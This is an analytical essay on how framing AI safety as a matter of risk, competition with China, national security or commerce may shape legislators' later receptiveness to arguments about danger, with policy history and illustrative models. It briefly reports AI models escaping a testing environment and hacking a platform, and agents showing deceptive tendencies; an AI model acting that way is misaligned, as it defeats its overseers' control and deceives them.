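# How framing AI safety in public messages affects later receptiveness to safety arguments

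## The question and the terms it needs

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because people misuse them or because nobody can control them. Researchers, campaigners, companies and governments all argue for it in public, but they give different reasons. Some talk about the danger. Others say that safe AI will help the country win a technology race, protect its secrets, or sell better. Social scientists use the term "framing" for this choice of reason. A frame can win or lose support immediately, and it may also affect how the same listener later responds to the argument that AI is dangerous in itself.

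Suppose that for two years, everyone who visits a legislator to talk about AI safety gives her the same argument: companies should test their models before release because tested models are reliable, reliable models sell around the world, and that keeps the country ahead of China. She finds this sensible and votes for a testing bill. In the third year, a visitor asks her for a law that slows down work on the most powerful models. He argues that their makers may soon be unable to control them, and he admits that the slowdown could reduce the country's lead.

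Two years of talk about China may have made his request harder for her to accept, because she has learned to judge AI bills by what they do for the lead over China, and this one does badly by that standard. The talk may also have made it easier, since she already treats AI safety as a serious subject and has a vote on record in its favour. Or it may have made no difference, and she would have given him the same answer on her first day in office. All three explanations are easy to come up with, which is a reason to distrust each of them until someone has measured the effect.

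Her situation is close to a real one. In September 2026 Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called for a pause on frontier AI (the most advanced systems) and for a treaty with China, according to MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*. President Trump had argued that week that further restrictions could undermine American competitiveness, and Representative Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, argued similarly at the event where Casar spoke. That exchange can't show what effect earlier talk of competition had. Guthrie may have held his view before any safety advocate mentioned China to him, and opponents of regulation also make the China argument. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) collects examples from officials and AI companies.

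### What safety arguments claim and what they ask for

People who argue that AI could do grave harm mostly have one of two things in mind. The first is misuse, where a person uses an AI system to hurt others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), whose writing team included over 100 independent experts, counts criminal use, manipulation, cyberattacks and the development of biological or chemical weapons as misuse. The evidence includes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers also added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons.

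The other is loss of control: the risk that an AI system acts against human intentions and nobody can stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas such as autonomous operation. According to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into Hugging Face, an AI development platform.

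Either claim can support a modest request or an enormous one. Several bills before the US Congress in 2026 give an idea of the range:

- The FRONTIER Act, from one Democrat and one Republican, would require independent audits of AI companies and let the government step in when a model poses catastrophic risk.
- The AI Kill Switch Act, also bipartisan, would make developers keep the ability to shut their systems down. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).
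- The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, would permanently prohibit AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most tasks. It would also pause the most advanced development until a new federal department has written safety rules.

Outside Congress, the group Irreplaceable wants to halt all frontier AI development. Sanders has urged Trump and President Xi Jinping of China to negotiate a treaty. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), there was still no clear consensus at the start of December 2026 on which ideas might reach final legislation.

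The size of the request matters a good deal for the legislator. Testing might well help a country compete, so someone who wants to beat China and someone who fears losing control can both vote for it. A pause tends to divide them, though not completely. Casar argues that an American pause would slow China as well, because Chinese developers train their models on American ones. But the legislator has to accept that extra argument to support a pause, and she needs nothing like it to support testing. So if researchers found that competition talk did no harm to a later request for testing, the finding should only partly reassure a visitor who wants a slowdown.

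### Frames

A frame is the reason or aspect of an issue that a message puts first. The usual academic definition is broader. Robert Entman wrote in 1993 that framing an issue means picking out "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more prominent, so as to promote a particular definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* reproduces the passage. In the legislator's case, the reason is the part that matters, and the easiest way to see it is to keep the request the same and change only what follows the word "because".

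- Risk frame: "Companies should test their models before release, because a model that nobody can stop could cost millions of lives."
- Competitive frame: "Companies should test their models before release, because that is how we stay ahead of China."
- National-interest frame: "Companies should test their models before release, because a careless release could hand our secrets to a foreign government."
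- Commercial frame: "Companies should test their models before release, because hospitals and banks won't buy a model they can't trust."

The risk frame presents safety as worth having because AI could do grave harm. The competitive, national-interest and commercial frames are instrumental frames, which present safety as a means to something else.

In a weaker version of the competitive frame, the speaker claims only that safety will not make the country lose. The blogger Scott Alexander has argued this way. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* summarizes his case, and among his points are that the United States has roughly ten times China's computing power and that safety regulation adds at most 1–2% to the cost of training a model. This argument removes an objection to safety but gives no reason to want it, so the speaker still needs another reason, which may well be danger.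 Listeners who hear the weak version may therefore hear more about risk than those who hear the strong version.

Some researchers divide frames differently. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, names economic, geopolitical and ethical frames as the prominent ones in American AI policy. The economic and geopolitical frames overlap heavily with the instrumental frames above. The ethical frame is a poor match for the risk frame because it includes harms such as a wrongful arrest after a facial recognition error, which is very different from losing control of an AI system, so results about "ethical" messages need some care when applied to the risk frame.

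Speakers can also use the same frame to argue for different policies. In KMUW's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar calls his proposed ban on superintelligence "a baseline national security issue". Trump also appeals to national strength, but concludes that restrictions would help China. Someone who hears both men learns to think about AI in terms of the nation's position, and could support either policy.

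### Ending opinion and later receptiveness

Asking whether the second message became "harder to accept" conflates the opinion a person ends with after hearing everything with later receptiveness, which is how far a later risk-framed argument moves that person. The two do not necessarily rise and fall together.

Suppose researchers ask people to rate their support for an AI slowdown from 0 to 100, give them an argument about loss of control, and then ask again. One group has heard nothing about AI safety beforehand, and another has heard the competitive frame. The invented scores below show two ways the second group might respond.

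| What the group heard first | Support before the risk argument | Support after it | Movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 55 | +15 |
| Competitive frame, possible result A | 52 | 58 | +6 |
| Competitive frame, possible result B | 25 | 45 | +20 |

In result A, the competition group ends up 3 points more favourable to a slowdown than the group that heard nothing, but the risk argument moved it 9 points less. A critic of competition talk could cite the smaller shift, in the last column, while a defender could cite the higher final support, in the column before it. In result B, the risk argument moved the competition group 5 points more than the group that heard nothing, but the competition group still ended up 10 points less favourable.

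Movement is also hard to interpret on its own. The small movement in result A might mean that the first message made people less responsive to warnings about danger. It could equally mean that the first message had already persuaded the people a warning would have persuaded. The large movement in result B could simply reflect that the group started lower and had more room to rise.

Which outcome matters more depends on what the advocate is doing. If the vote is next week, the legislator's ending opinion matters most, and how she arrived at it hardly matters. An organisation that expects to bring her new evidence about AI risk every few months for years should worry much more about her receptiveness, because a small loss could recur at each visit.

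### Compared with silence, or with the risk frame

If the competitive frame did harm, then an alternative would have gone better, but people often don't say which alternative they mean. The two obvious ones are that the listener heard nothing or heard the risk frame.

Spillover is a change in one attitude or behaviour caused by a message about another. The legislator's early visitors asked her to support testing. If their message also made her more or less worried about loss of control, that change is spillover.

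Crowding out happens when an instrumental reason leaves people caring less about the original reason than if they had heard nothing. Forgone spillover is a milder effect, in which the instrumental reason does no harm compared with silence but misses a gain that the original reason would have brought.

Suppose people who hear nothing rate their concern about dangerous AI at 50 out of 100, and people who hear the risk frame for testing rate theirs at 60. If people who hear the competitive frame rate theirs at 50, there is no crowding out, and the forgone spillover is 10 points. If they rate it at 42, the competitive frame has crowded out 8 points of concern that they would have had if they had heard nothing, and they are 18 points below the people who heard the risk frame.

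Two campaigners could both read the 50, 50 and 60 correctly and still disagree about whether the competitive frame does harm. One says it is harmless, because the people who heard it are exactly as concerned as people who heard nothing. Her colleague says the movement loses 10 points of concern every time someone uses it. They disagree about what the speaker would otherwise have said, and more data of the same kind would not settle that.

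For the legislator's early visitors, that depends partly on whether she would have agreed to meet someone who wanted to talk about catastrophe. If she would never have agreed, the realistic alternative was silence, and they lost nothing by forgoing the spillover. If she would have listened to either message, the 10 points are a real loss, which they would have to weigh against whatever the competitive frame gained for the testing bill. Crowding out is a more serious finding, because it means she would have been more concerned about the danger if they had not visited at all, and only the votes for testing can justify the visits.

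Each comparison can be made for each outcome, so the complaint that "the China argument backfires" has at least four meanings. A study could support one without providing evidence about the other three.

### Whose response

Besides the legislator, the general public, committed partisans, officials and foreign governments hear these messages, and they may not all respond alike.

The public already seems fairly receptive to safety. AP reports that in a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents a survey in seven countries in which respondents chose between packages of rules. On average they preferred safety to innovation and international to national regulation, and political ideology did not shape their support for regulating AI. People with these preferences might not need to hear about China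 at all, although choosing a package in a survey requires no sacrifice and a real slowdown might require some.

Partisans may respond to the speaker as much as to the reason. Trump has dismissed warnings of catastrophic AI risk as a "HOAX", so a risk frame may now sound to some of his supporters like the other side's argument. If a message moved Trump's supporters one way and their opponents the other, a national average could show no effect. The bipartisan bills show that the division is not complete, and it may be fairly new. Schiff's *How new issues become polarized* describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and uses a survey of 129 state legislators in 44 states to examine how partisanship develops.

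Researchers can rarely experiment on officials, who have staff, lobbyists and colleagues to answer to. Schiff and Schiff (2023) did so in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* by emailing more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some emails emphasised technological competition and others ethical implications, and the two kinds drew equal engagement. Their 2024 account of the work, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*, adds that this held regardless of party. This is good evidence that emphasising competition is not the only way to get a legislator's attention. But engagement here meant clicking a link, or registering for or attending a webinar, which is neither of the two outcomes above. An office that clicks on a story about competition with China may be no more or less open to slowing AI development two years later.

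Foreign governments are the hardest audience to study and the one that matters most for a treaty. Casar wants an "enforceable and verifiable" agreement with China, so officials in Beijing would have to believe that the American proposal was about safety after hearing American politicians describe safety as a way to beat them. Some people who care about AI safety have been uneasy about this for years. *Careless talk on US-China AI competition*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected to a newsletter's coverage of the subject in August 2023 because some ways of discussing it support a conflict-oriented mindset. Neither a survey of citizens nor an experiment on state legislators can test that worry, which is about how governments and the people around them come to see each other.

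## Identifying the reason a message gives for AI safety

To measure how a competitive frame affects listeners, researchers must first be able to recognise one. This is easy when four invented sentences differ only after the word "because", but harder with real messages. An op-ed can open with China, spend a paragraph on deceptive AI systems and end with business adoption. An essay with "America First" in its title can base its argument on human survival.

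### Three questions to ask

The vocabulary of a message is a poor guide to its reason, so it helps to ignore the vocabulary and ask:

1. What good does the message promise?
2. What does the listener have to believe for that promise to matter to her?
3. Suppose safety became costly to the national lead. Would this reason still count in its favour?

Asking about a safety measure's drawbacks separates messages that otherwise sound alike. Suppose one visitor tells the legislator that testing keeps America ahead, and another tells her that it keeps dangerous models away from the public. She could vote for the same bill for either reason. If she then learns that testing would delay every American model by a year, the first argument becomes a reason to vote against the bill. The second is just as strong as before, although she may decide that a year is too long to wait.

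Most public arguments for AI safety fall into five kinds.

| Kind of message | Good it promises | What the listener must believe | If safety became costly to the national lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety helps to win | A bigger lead | The country is in a race that it needs to win | The reason turns against safety |
| Safety costs little in the race | No loss of the lead | The same, and that the cost really is small | The reason disappears |
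| Unsafe or stolen AI is a security threat | Protection from enemies and criminals | Hostile people will steal or misuse AI | It depends on whether the threat is worse than a smaller lead |
| Safety builds trust and sales | More customers | Buyers notice safety and reward it | The reason holds only while buyers still pay for safety |
| AI is dangerous in itself | Avoiding grave harm | AI could do grave harm, whoever builds it | The reason still supports safety, though other reasons may outweigh it |

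The competitive frame has a strong version, "helps to win", and a weak version, "costs little". The security message uses the national-interest frame, the sales message the commercial frame, and the message about danger the risk frame.

Messages about biological weapons are hard to classify because a speaker can present the weapons as a matter of security or of danger. Looking at who suffers in the story usually helps. The message is about the nation if a foreign enemy uses a stolen American model against Americans, and about the technology if anyone anywhere could start a pandemic. In the second case, the listener doesn't need to have an enemy in mind to be worried.

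### Four arguments, sorted

The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety and the US-China Arms Race* (2024) relies almost entirely on the reason "safety costs little". The Center responded to the line "We can't lose to China", which often ends conversations about AI rules, by asking whether the United States could still win if it required companies to test powerful models before release. It defined winning as leading in innovation, turning that innovation into economic growth, and fielding better military technology. It estimated that testing would probably cost less than 0.5% of the upfront cost of training a model. It also expected businesses to adopt tested models because they would trust them more, and it saw no military disadvantage because the government could arrange to get models before the public did.

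The Center called zero-sum competition a dangerous framework but set that concern aside to limit the paper's scope. Accepting an opponent's premise is a fair way to answer them, but the legislator still needs a reason to want safety.

Two weeks later, Claudia Wilson, the Center's senior policy analyst, made the same case in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety* (2024), written for Tech Policy Press, and filled in some of what was missing. Near the start, she explained why testing is needed. Iranian and Chinese actors had already tried to use ChatGPT for cyberattacks, she wrote, and AI agents had shown deceptive tendencies and might choose harmful actions while pursuing their goals. She then estimated that a good set of tests would cost about $235,000, or 0.12% of the $191 million it cost to train Google's Gemini.

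So her article contains the risk frame and most of the others. One way to classify a mixed message like this is to remove each reason in turn and see how much of the text depends on it. Wilson's case that testing won't make America lose its lead still holds without the paragraphs on misuse and deception, but removing China would eliminate the article's opening, its section on military advantage and its conclusion. The article is therefore a competitive message that includes a risk argument, and anyone studying its later effects would have to take into account that readers saw both.

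The trust argument is weaker than the cost argument in both texts. Wilson reported that 5% of American businesses were using AI and that 39% of Americans would trust it at work. Those figures show that trust was low, but not that mandatory testing would raise it. One could also object that if customers reward safety, companies should test without a law. Wilson's comparison with aviation suggests an answer, since passengers can't inspect planes and one airline's crash can frighten every airline's customers. But customer trust gives little reason to require testing of a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory.

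The military argument depends on exempting the military. Security agencies keep their advantage because tests before public release don't apply to the systems they get earlier. But someone who worries about losing control of AI would want those systems tested more than most. A few months later, the Center for AI Policy's own *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned of devastating consequences if AI malfunctioned on the battlefield. Asking for civilian tests first doesn't contradict that warning, but the competitive frame has shaped the request so that it leaves out military testing, which the risk frame would have made a high priority.

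In his 2025 Astral Codex Ten essay, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander estimated that safety rules would add 1–2% to the cost of training an AI model. He put the cost of testing at perhaps $25 million for a model that costs $25 billion or more to train, or about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him to multiply that by ten to allow for complexity, staff and delay, so he used 1%, then added another 1% for the rules that safety advocates were likely to ask for next. Even with a 2% added cost, America's tenfold lead in computing power would let it train a model about 9.8 times the size of China's best.

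He then made the stronger claim that safety rules might help America win the race. Security measures that keep a hostile AI from hacking its way out of a data centre also keep Chinese spies from hacking in. Tags that let governments track chips would help monitor a future international pause and make it harder to smuggle chips to China. But he said it was too early to know whether the overall effect on the race would be positive or negative.

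Alexander also wrote that the threat from China would become a relevant objection if safety rules grew strong enough to slow American AI substantially and China solved its chip shortage. He added in a footnote that he accepted the race framework only for the purposes of the essay. A campaigner can use his argument to support disclosure, testing and audits, but not an American pause. On pauses, Alexander answered that most people who want one want China to pause too.

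In *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Werner (2025) asked for cooperation with China, mainly because AI could help people launch cyber and biological attacks and humans could lose control of it. They wrote that both countries share an interest in the survival of the human race. Although their title is the most nationalist of the four, their appeals to American interests were secondary. They also praised deal-making, appealed to President Trump's wish to be remembered as a peacemaker, and suggested that American leadership on safety could make American products more attractive abroad.

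That reason still holds if a country loses its lead, because such a catastrophe wouldn't spare whichever country was ahead. But Brundage and Werner don't quite ask the reader to accept that loss. They say America could cooperate while still competing vigorously, and that China would eventually get very powerful AI whatever America did. So their essay uses a risk frame, but they put it in the language of competition and try to limit how much America would have to give up.

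### Opponents start from the same premise

The competitive frame works only if listeners believe that the country is in a race it has to win, and opponents of regulation rely on the same belief. The American Edge Project, a Meta-funded policy group, ran advertisements in 2025 about protecting America's competitive edge. In 2024, a website that received money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz urged Californians to oppose SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, because it would "let China take the lead on AI". Both examples come from Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history of the race idea from 2017 to 2026. The American Mind's *We Shouldn’t Let Blue States Dictate Our AI Policy* makes the national-interest version of the argument, claiming that fifty sets of state rules would cripple national security.

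A message can use the word "safety" while arguing for something else. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote, in a post that Transformer quotes, that "the real threat to AI safety" is letting any other nation set the global standard. A program that counted keywords would classify this as a safety message. But Bessent was responding to Senator Sanders's call for international cooperation on regulation, and the benefit he promises is American control of the standard.

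In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri calls the opponents' argument the "Regulation Sacrifice" and says it assumes that deregulation produces a lasting lead, that regulation slows companies down appreciably, and that the speed gained is worth more to national security than the oversight given up. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false. He deliberately argues on the opponents' terms, so his article is partly an instrumental case for safety.

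Abiri and Alexander both defend regulation, but they disagree about how secure America's lead in AI is. In his essay, Alexander says America has room for rules because its lead in computing power is so large. Abiri says in his article that the lead is too fragile to be worth sacrificing safety for, since the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. Both can be right, because one is describing computing power and the other performance. But a legislator who hears both arguments is told that the lead is safe and that it is vanishing. The only reasoning the two arguments share is that she should judge AI rules by what they do for national power.

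When a message promises victory over China, it helps to ask what the speaker would count as victory. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed safety regulation but also worked to loosen export controls on chips. Alexander comes close to saying that opponents of safety regulation don't mean what they say about China. He reported an estimate that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and argued that selling advanced chips to China could shrink that advantage to about 1.7 times, far more than any safety rule would. Transformer's account makes Sacks's position look less like hypocrisy, because he defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and selling chips is a way to win on that definition.

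### How race language spread

The premise was circulating well before most safety advocates had to deal with it. China's government published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030, and American defence and technology circles noticed at once. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors.

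That same year, two Cambridge researchers, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, warned about this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*. They thought that a real race could lead developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely, and that talk of a race could help to bring one about. Ó hÉigeartaigh later called the story of a race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". He also co-wrote the paper behind Transformer's history, so that history comes from people who had already taken a side.

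People who worried about AI catastrophe also helped spread the language of an AI race. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Transformer traces part of the motive to a belief that the first country to build human-level AI would gain an irreversible advantage. Jason Matheny, one of the officials it links to the policy, had researched existential risk at Oxford. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed in 2024 that a group of allied countries scale up quickly while denying rivals the chips. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that shaped this thinking.

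The 2023 forum complaint about careless talk on China came from within the AI safety community and concerned a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which exists to reduce catastrophic risk. The writer objected especially to sentences in which "China" smuggles chips, buys chips and builds factories, as if companies, smugglers and ministries were a single actor with one plan. This habit is milder than calling for victory, but probably more common.

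Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, points out that the word "safety" doesn't appear in that year's statement on AI by the Group of Seven rich democracies. In 2023 the same group produced a code of conduct that covered testing for biological threats. Kraus attributes much, but not all, of this shift to Trump's return to office. France had already joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose European rules for general-purpose models, so that European companies could compete in "the global race of AI".

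American policy then emphasized the AI race. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opened by declaring a race for "global dominance". In December, Trump signed an order against differing state AI laws. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), promises security and "dominance across many domains" in its first sentence. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the plan and the order among the president's achievements, alongside his removal of the previous administration's AI policies.

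Security returned to official messaging in June 2026, alongside the goal of dominance. Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, 2026) aims to harden government and private computer systems and protect American technology from theft by adversaries. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarizes the order's view of AI as "both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector". The order is an official version of the "unsafe or stolen AI" message. It calls for more protection, whereas the same administration's race language had mostly accompanied calls for less regulation.

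On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. The order's stated reason, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name"* (2026), is that the government's words should reflect "limitless opportunities". This is awkward for safety campaigners, who have long used "superintelligence" for what they fear.

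A few days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to ensure that America "continues to lead the World", according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils ‘Super Intelligence Force’ as US races ahead in AI*. Its leader, Jay Clayton, said that "the risk of not being first is high". Yet the Force also has 120 days to examine AI's risks and opportunities, and to look at how the government learns of breaches and hacks, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Some work on risk is therefore part of an effort presented as competition, which is roughly what advocates of the competitive frame would hope for.

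Chinese officials and researchers also read these texts. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant remarked that its first line made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The evidence here is a single remark, passed on by a critic of race language. Alexander and Brundage and Werner similarly predicted that American restraint would make it easier for cautious people in Beijing to make their case. Both claims are plausible, but neither has much evidence behind it yet.

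### The renamed institutes

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023 and had dropped "safety" from its name by the middle of 2025. The two cases differ in what the governments said and in what happened afterwards, so they are not clean examples of relabelling.

On 14 February 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Days earlier, at a summit in Paris, US Vice President Vance had criticised "hand-wringing about safety". The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gave several reasons for the change. The institute would protect national security, fight crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and raise public confidence so that more people used AI and the economy grew. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change".

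The Center for AI Policy was uneasy that the new focus covered harms with a clear perpetrator, and compared this to worrying only about who is flying a plane and ignoring whether the plane is safe. Its unease was reasonable, since the announcement never mentioned loss of control. Ten days later, however, Kyle made a fuller statement, which the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025) records. He again named weapons, cyberattacks and crime, but he also cited the 2025 International AI Safety Report's warning that risks might come "from the models themselves", and said the institute would be critical to dealing with them.

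People who saw only the announcement heard about enemies, criminals and growth, while people who read the statement to Parliament were also told that AI might be dangerous in itself. Kyle also claimed that the new name fitted priorities the team had always had. That is mostly fair, but Kraus notes that the institute had pledged in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, and the government was now ruling out work on bias. The AI Security Institute has kept its name and describes its mission as giving governments a scientific understanding of "the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning enemies.

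The American change went further. On 3 June 2025 the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) names cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons among the "demonstrable risks" the center would test for, but it doesn't list loss of control. The center's other duties were to assess adversaries' AI systems, resist burdensome foreign regulation and ensure American "dominance" of international standards.

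Observers at the time played down the change. MLex's *New US AI center reflects change in branding, not role* attributed it to Republican aversion to the word "safety". Chris MacKenzie, speaking for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the survival of the core mission.

In the autumn of 2026, the centre got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* describes a continuing role in testing advanced models before release. But the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* found that the centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. This suggests that a competitive label protected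 the centre less than its defenders might have hoped in 2025, though these problems can't be attributed to the names.

### Is security only a new label?

Anton Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, thought that relabelling safety as security would fail. He wrote after the Paris summit, when people who wanted AI safety rules were telling each other to "learn to speak Republican". In 2023, he argued, politicians had not yet formed opinions about AI, so advocates could talk to conservatives about national security and to liberals about big technology companies. By 2025 politicians had opinions and knew who had wanted what, so they would recognize a reframed proposal as exactly what the other side had asked for the year before.

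Leicht's example is Saulus, a well-known head of AI safety who comes back to Congress as Paulus, head of AI security. Paulus still wants limits on releasing models openly and still warns about loss of control. Someone will ask him how security differs from safety, and he can't answer that "security sounds great to Republicans". Leicht concluded that the agenda has to change before the name does, and that advocates should decide which old demands they would give up. He noted that adding secure data centres and tough export controls to the old list hadn't removed its political baggage.

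Leicht based this argument on political judgement, not measurements, and he conceded that a new label might catch on given enough time. His argument is also about people who scrutinise AI policy closely, not voters who have never heard the old label and so have nothing to compare the new one with.

The best reply is that Paulus may have a good answer. The Center for AI Policy, which had its own doubts about the British renaming, said that safety means preventing harm in general, while security usually implies an attacker. Theft of a powerful model is a real problem that calls for guarded data centres and vetted staff, whether or not the model would ever escape human control. Paulus can truthfully say so to anyone. He can also point to measures that Saulus never pressed for, which is the change of substance Leicht demanded.

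One reader made a bolder reply under Leicht's essay. He agreed that safety and security differ, suggesting that safety concerns the harm we might do to others, while security concerns the question "What harm might be done to us?" He thought governments respond to the second and should treat AI itself as a potential adversary. But a listener can believe that AI is an adversary only if she believes it could escape human control, which the risk frame also requires. Judged by what the listener has to accept, his argument uses the risk frame for an audience of defence officials.

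Theft is a good reason for Paulus to give when he asks for locks on data centres. It doesn't justify a pause, so if he asks for one, a legislator who has only ever heard him talk about spies will reasonably want to know why.

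## How a first message can affect the response to a second

The legislator's early visitors told her that testing would keep the country ahead of China, which may well be true, and never claimed that AI was harmless. If two years of this make her less willing to consider a pause, the visitors have changed her response to an argument they never mentioned. Political scientists usually explain such changes with a simple arithmetic model of how people weigh considerations against each other. Psychology suggests several other explanations, some of which predict that the early visits would make her more willing to consider a pause.

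### Considerations and their weights

In the usual model, an attitude is a sum. A person has several considerations about a policy, such as its cost or its fairness. Each consideration has a value, which is how good or bad the policy looks on that point alone, and a weight, which is how much the point counts with her. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding up the results gives her attitude:

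attitude = (value 1 × weight 1) + (value 2 × weight 2) + ...

*A Source of Bias in Public Opinion Stability* (Druckman, Fein and Leeper, 2012) defines framing effects as changes in the weight people give to different considerations. It gives the example of an older experiment about a hate group that wanted to hold a public rally. People who read an editorial about free speech were more willing to allow the rally than people who read one about public safety. Most readers presumably already cared about both, and the editorial affected which one they had in mind when they answered.

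To apply the same idea to the legislator with invented numbers, suppose she considers only the danger of AI and the national lead. Testing scores +2 on danger, because it would catch some dangerous models, and +1 on the lead, because tested models sell better. A pause scores +3 on danger and -3 on the lead.

| What she heard first | Weight on danger | Weight on the lead | Attitude to testing | Attitude to a pause |
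|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk frame | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Competitive frame | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.3 | -1.2 |

She favours testing in every row, and changing the frame shifts her support by only 0.3. It shifts her support for a pause by 1.8, enough to turn mild support into opposition. This is because danger and the lead both favour testing, but danger favours a pause and the lead counts against one. Each 0.1 of weight that moves from danger to the lead lowers her support for testing by 0.1 and for a pause by 0.6. A campaigner who polled only on testing would conclude that the competitive frame was almost harmless.

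The effect on later receptiveness depends on what the next argument changes. Suppose the visitor in the third year talks about loss of control so vividly that the listener's weights become 0.6 and 0.4, whatever they were before. Her support for a pause then ends at 0.6. She has moved 1.8 points if she heard the competitive frame first and only 0.6 if she heard nothing. The competition talk therefore appears to have made her more receptive, but she moved further only because it had lowered her starting point.

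Now suppose that he leaves her weights alone and brings new evidence about danger, which raises the value of a pause on that point from 3 to 4. The evidence adds 0.5 to her attitude if she had heard nothing before, but only 0.3 if she had heard the competitive frame. This time she is less receptive, and she will discount the next piece of evidence in the same way unless something restores the weight she gives to danger. The weights in the table add up to one by assumption, so anyone who comes to care more about the lead must care less about danger. A real legislator might come to care more about both, because the visits made AI as a whole seem more important. Then there would be no crowding out, but a pause could still lose support. With weights of 0.6 on danger and 0.9 on the lead, she cares more about danger than if she had heard nothing, yet her attitude to a pause is -0.9.

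### How competition talk could do harm

If the legislator had never thought much about a race with China, her visitors have now persuaded her of the premise that opponents of a pause also rely on. In the model, this changes a value as well as a weight. A pause that scored -1 on the lead now scores -3, and it keeps that score even if a later speaker gets her to think about danger again.

People also sometimes work out what they care about by looking back at what they did and why. A legislator who voted for AI testing and told her voters it was about beating China may come to see herself as tough on China. If she had cast the same vote because a dangerous model frightened her, she would remember it as a vote about danger, and the next warning would fit with what she already believed about herself.

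When an advocate who spent two years talking about China comes back to talk about loss of control, a legislator may also wonder which reason he believed and whether he will have a third one next year. This is Leicht's Paulus problem from the legislator's point of view. It could be worst when the second reason is the sincere one, because the first then looks like a trick.

### How it could help

Most subjects never get any of a legislator's time. The China argument may get AI onto her staff's reading list, and they may then find the evidence on loss of control on their own. The visits may also make some claims familiar. Druckman and colleagues cite psychological research in which people saw information as more accurate after repeated exposure to it. "Test before release" may sound like common sense to her just because she has heard it in forty meetings.

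However, familiarity can only help a claim that someone has already made. Two years of talk about market share would not make the idea of deceptive AI systems familiar. Wilson's article for Tech Policy Press would at least have introduced readers to that idea, since it described deceptive AI agents before discussing China.

A first message can build trust. If an advocate gave a legislator accurate figures and the AI testing bill he promoted did not embarrass her, she has some reason to listen when he brings a less comfortable argument. Her vote for the bill may also make her more receptive, since people like to be consistent and a small first step can make a larger one feel natural. Researchers have tested this second possibility more for environmental issues than for AI.

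These explanations predict different things, which is useful because a researcher can look for the differences.

| What the first message changed | What should happen to a later argument about danger |
|---|---|
| The weights | It does worse for a pause and about the same for testing |
| A premise | It does worse for requests that cost the lead, mostly among people who did not already believe in a race |
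| Her view of her own motive | It does worse even for requests that cost the lead nothing, but only if she acted on the first message |
| Distrust of the speaker | It does worse from the same speaker and normally from a stranger |
| Attention | It gets more of a hearing from anyone, and so does an argument against safety |
| Familiarity | It does better where it repeats claims from the first message |
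| Trust in the speaker | It does better from the same speaker and normally from a stranger |
| Commitment | It does better if she acted on the first message and the new request resembles the old one |
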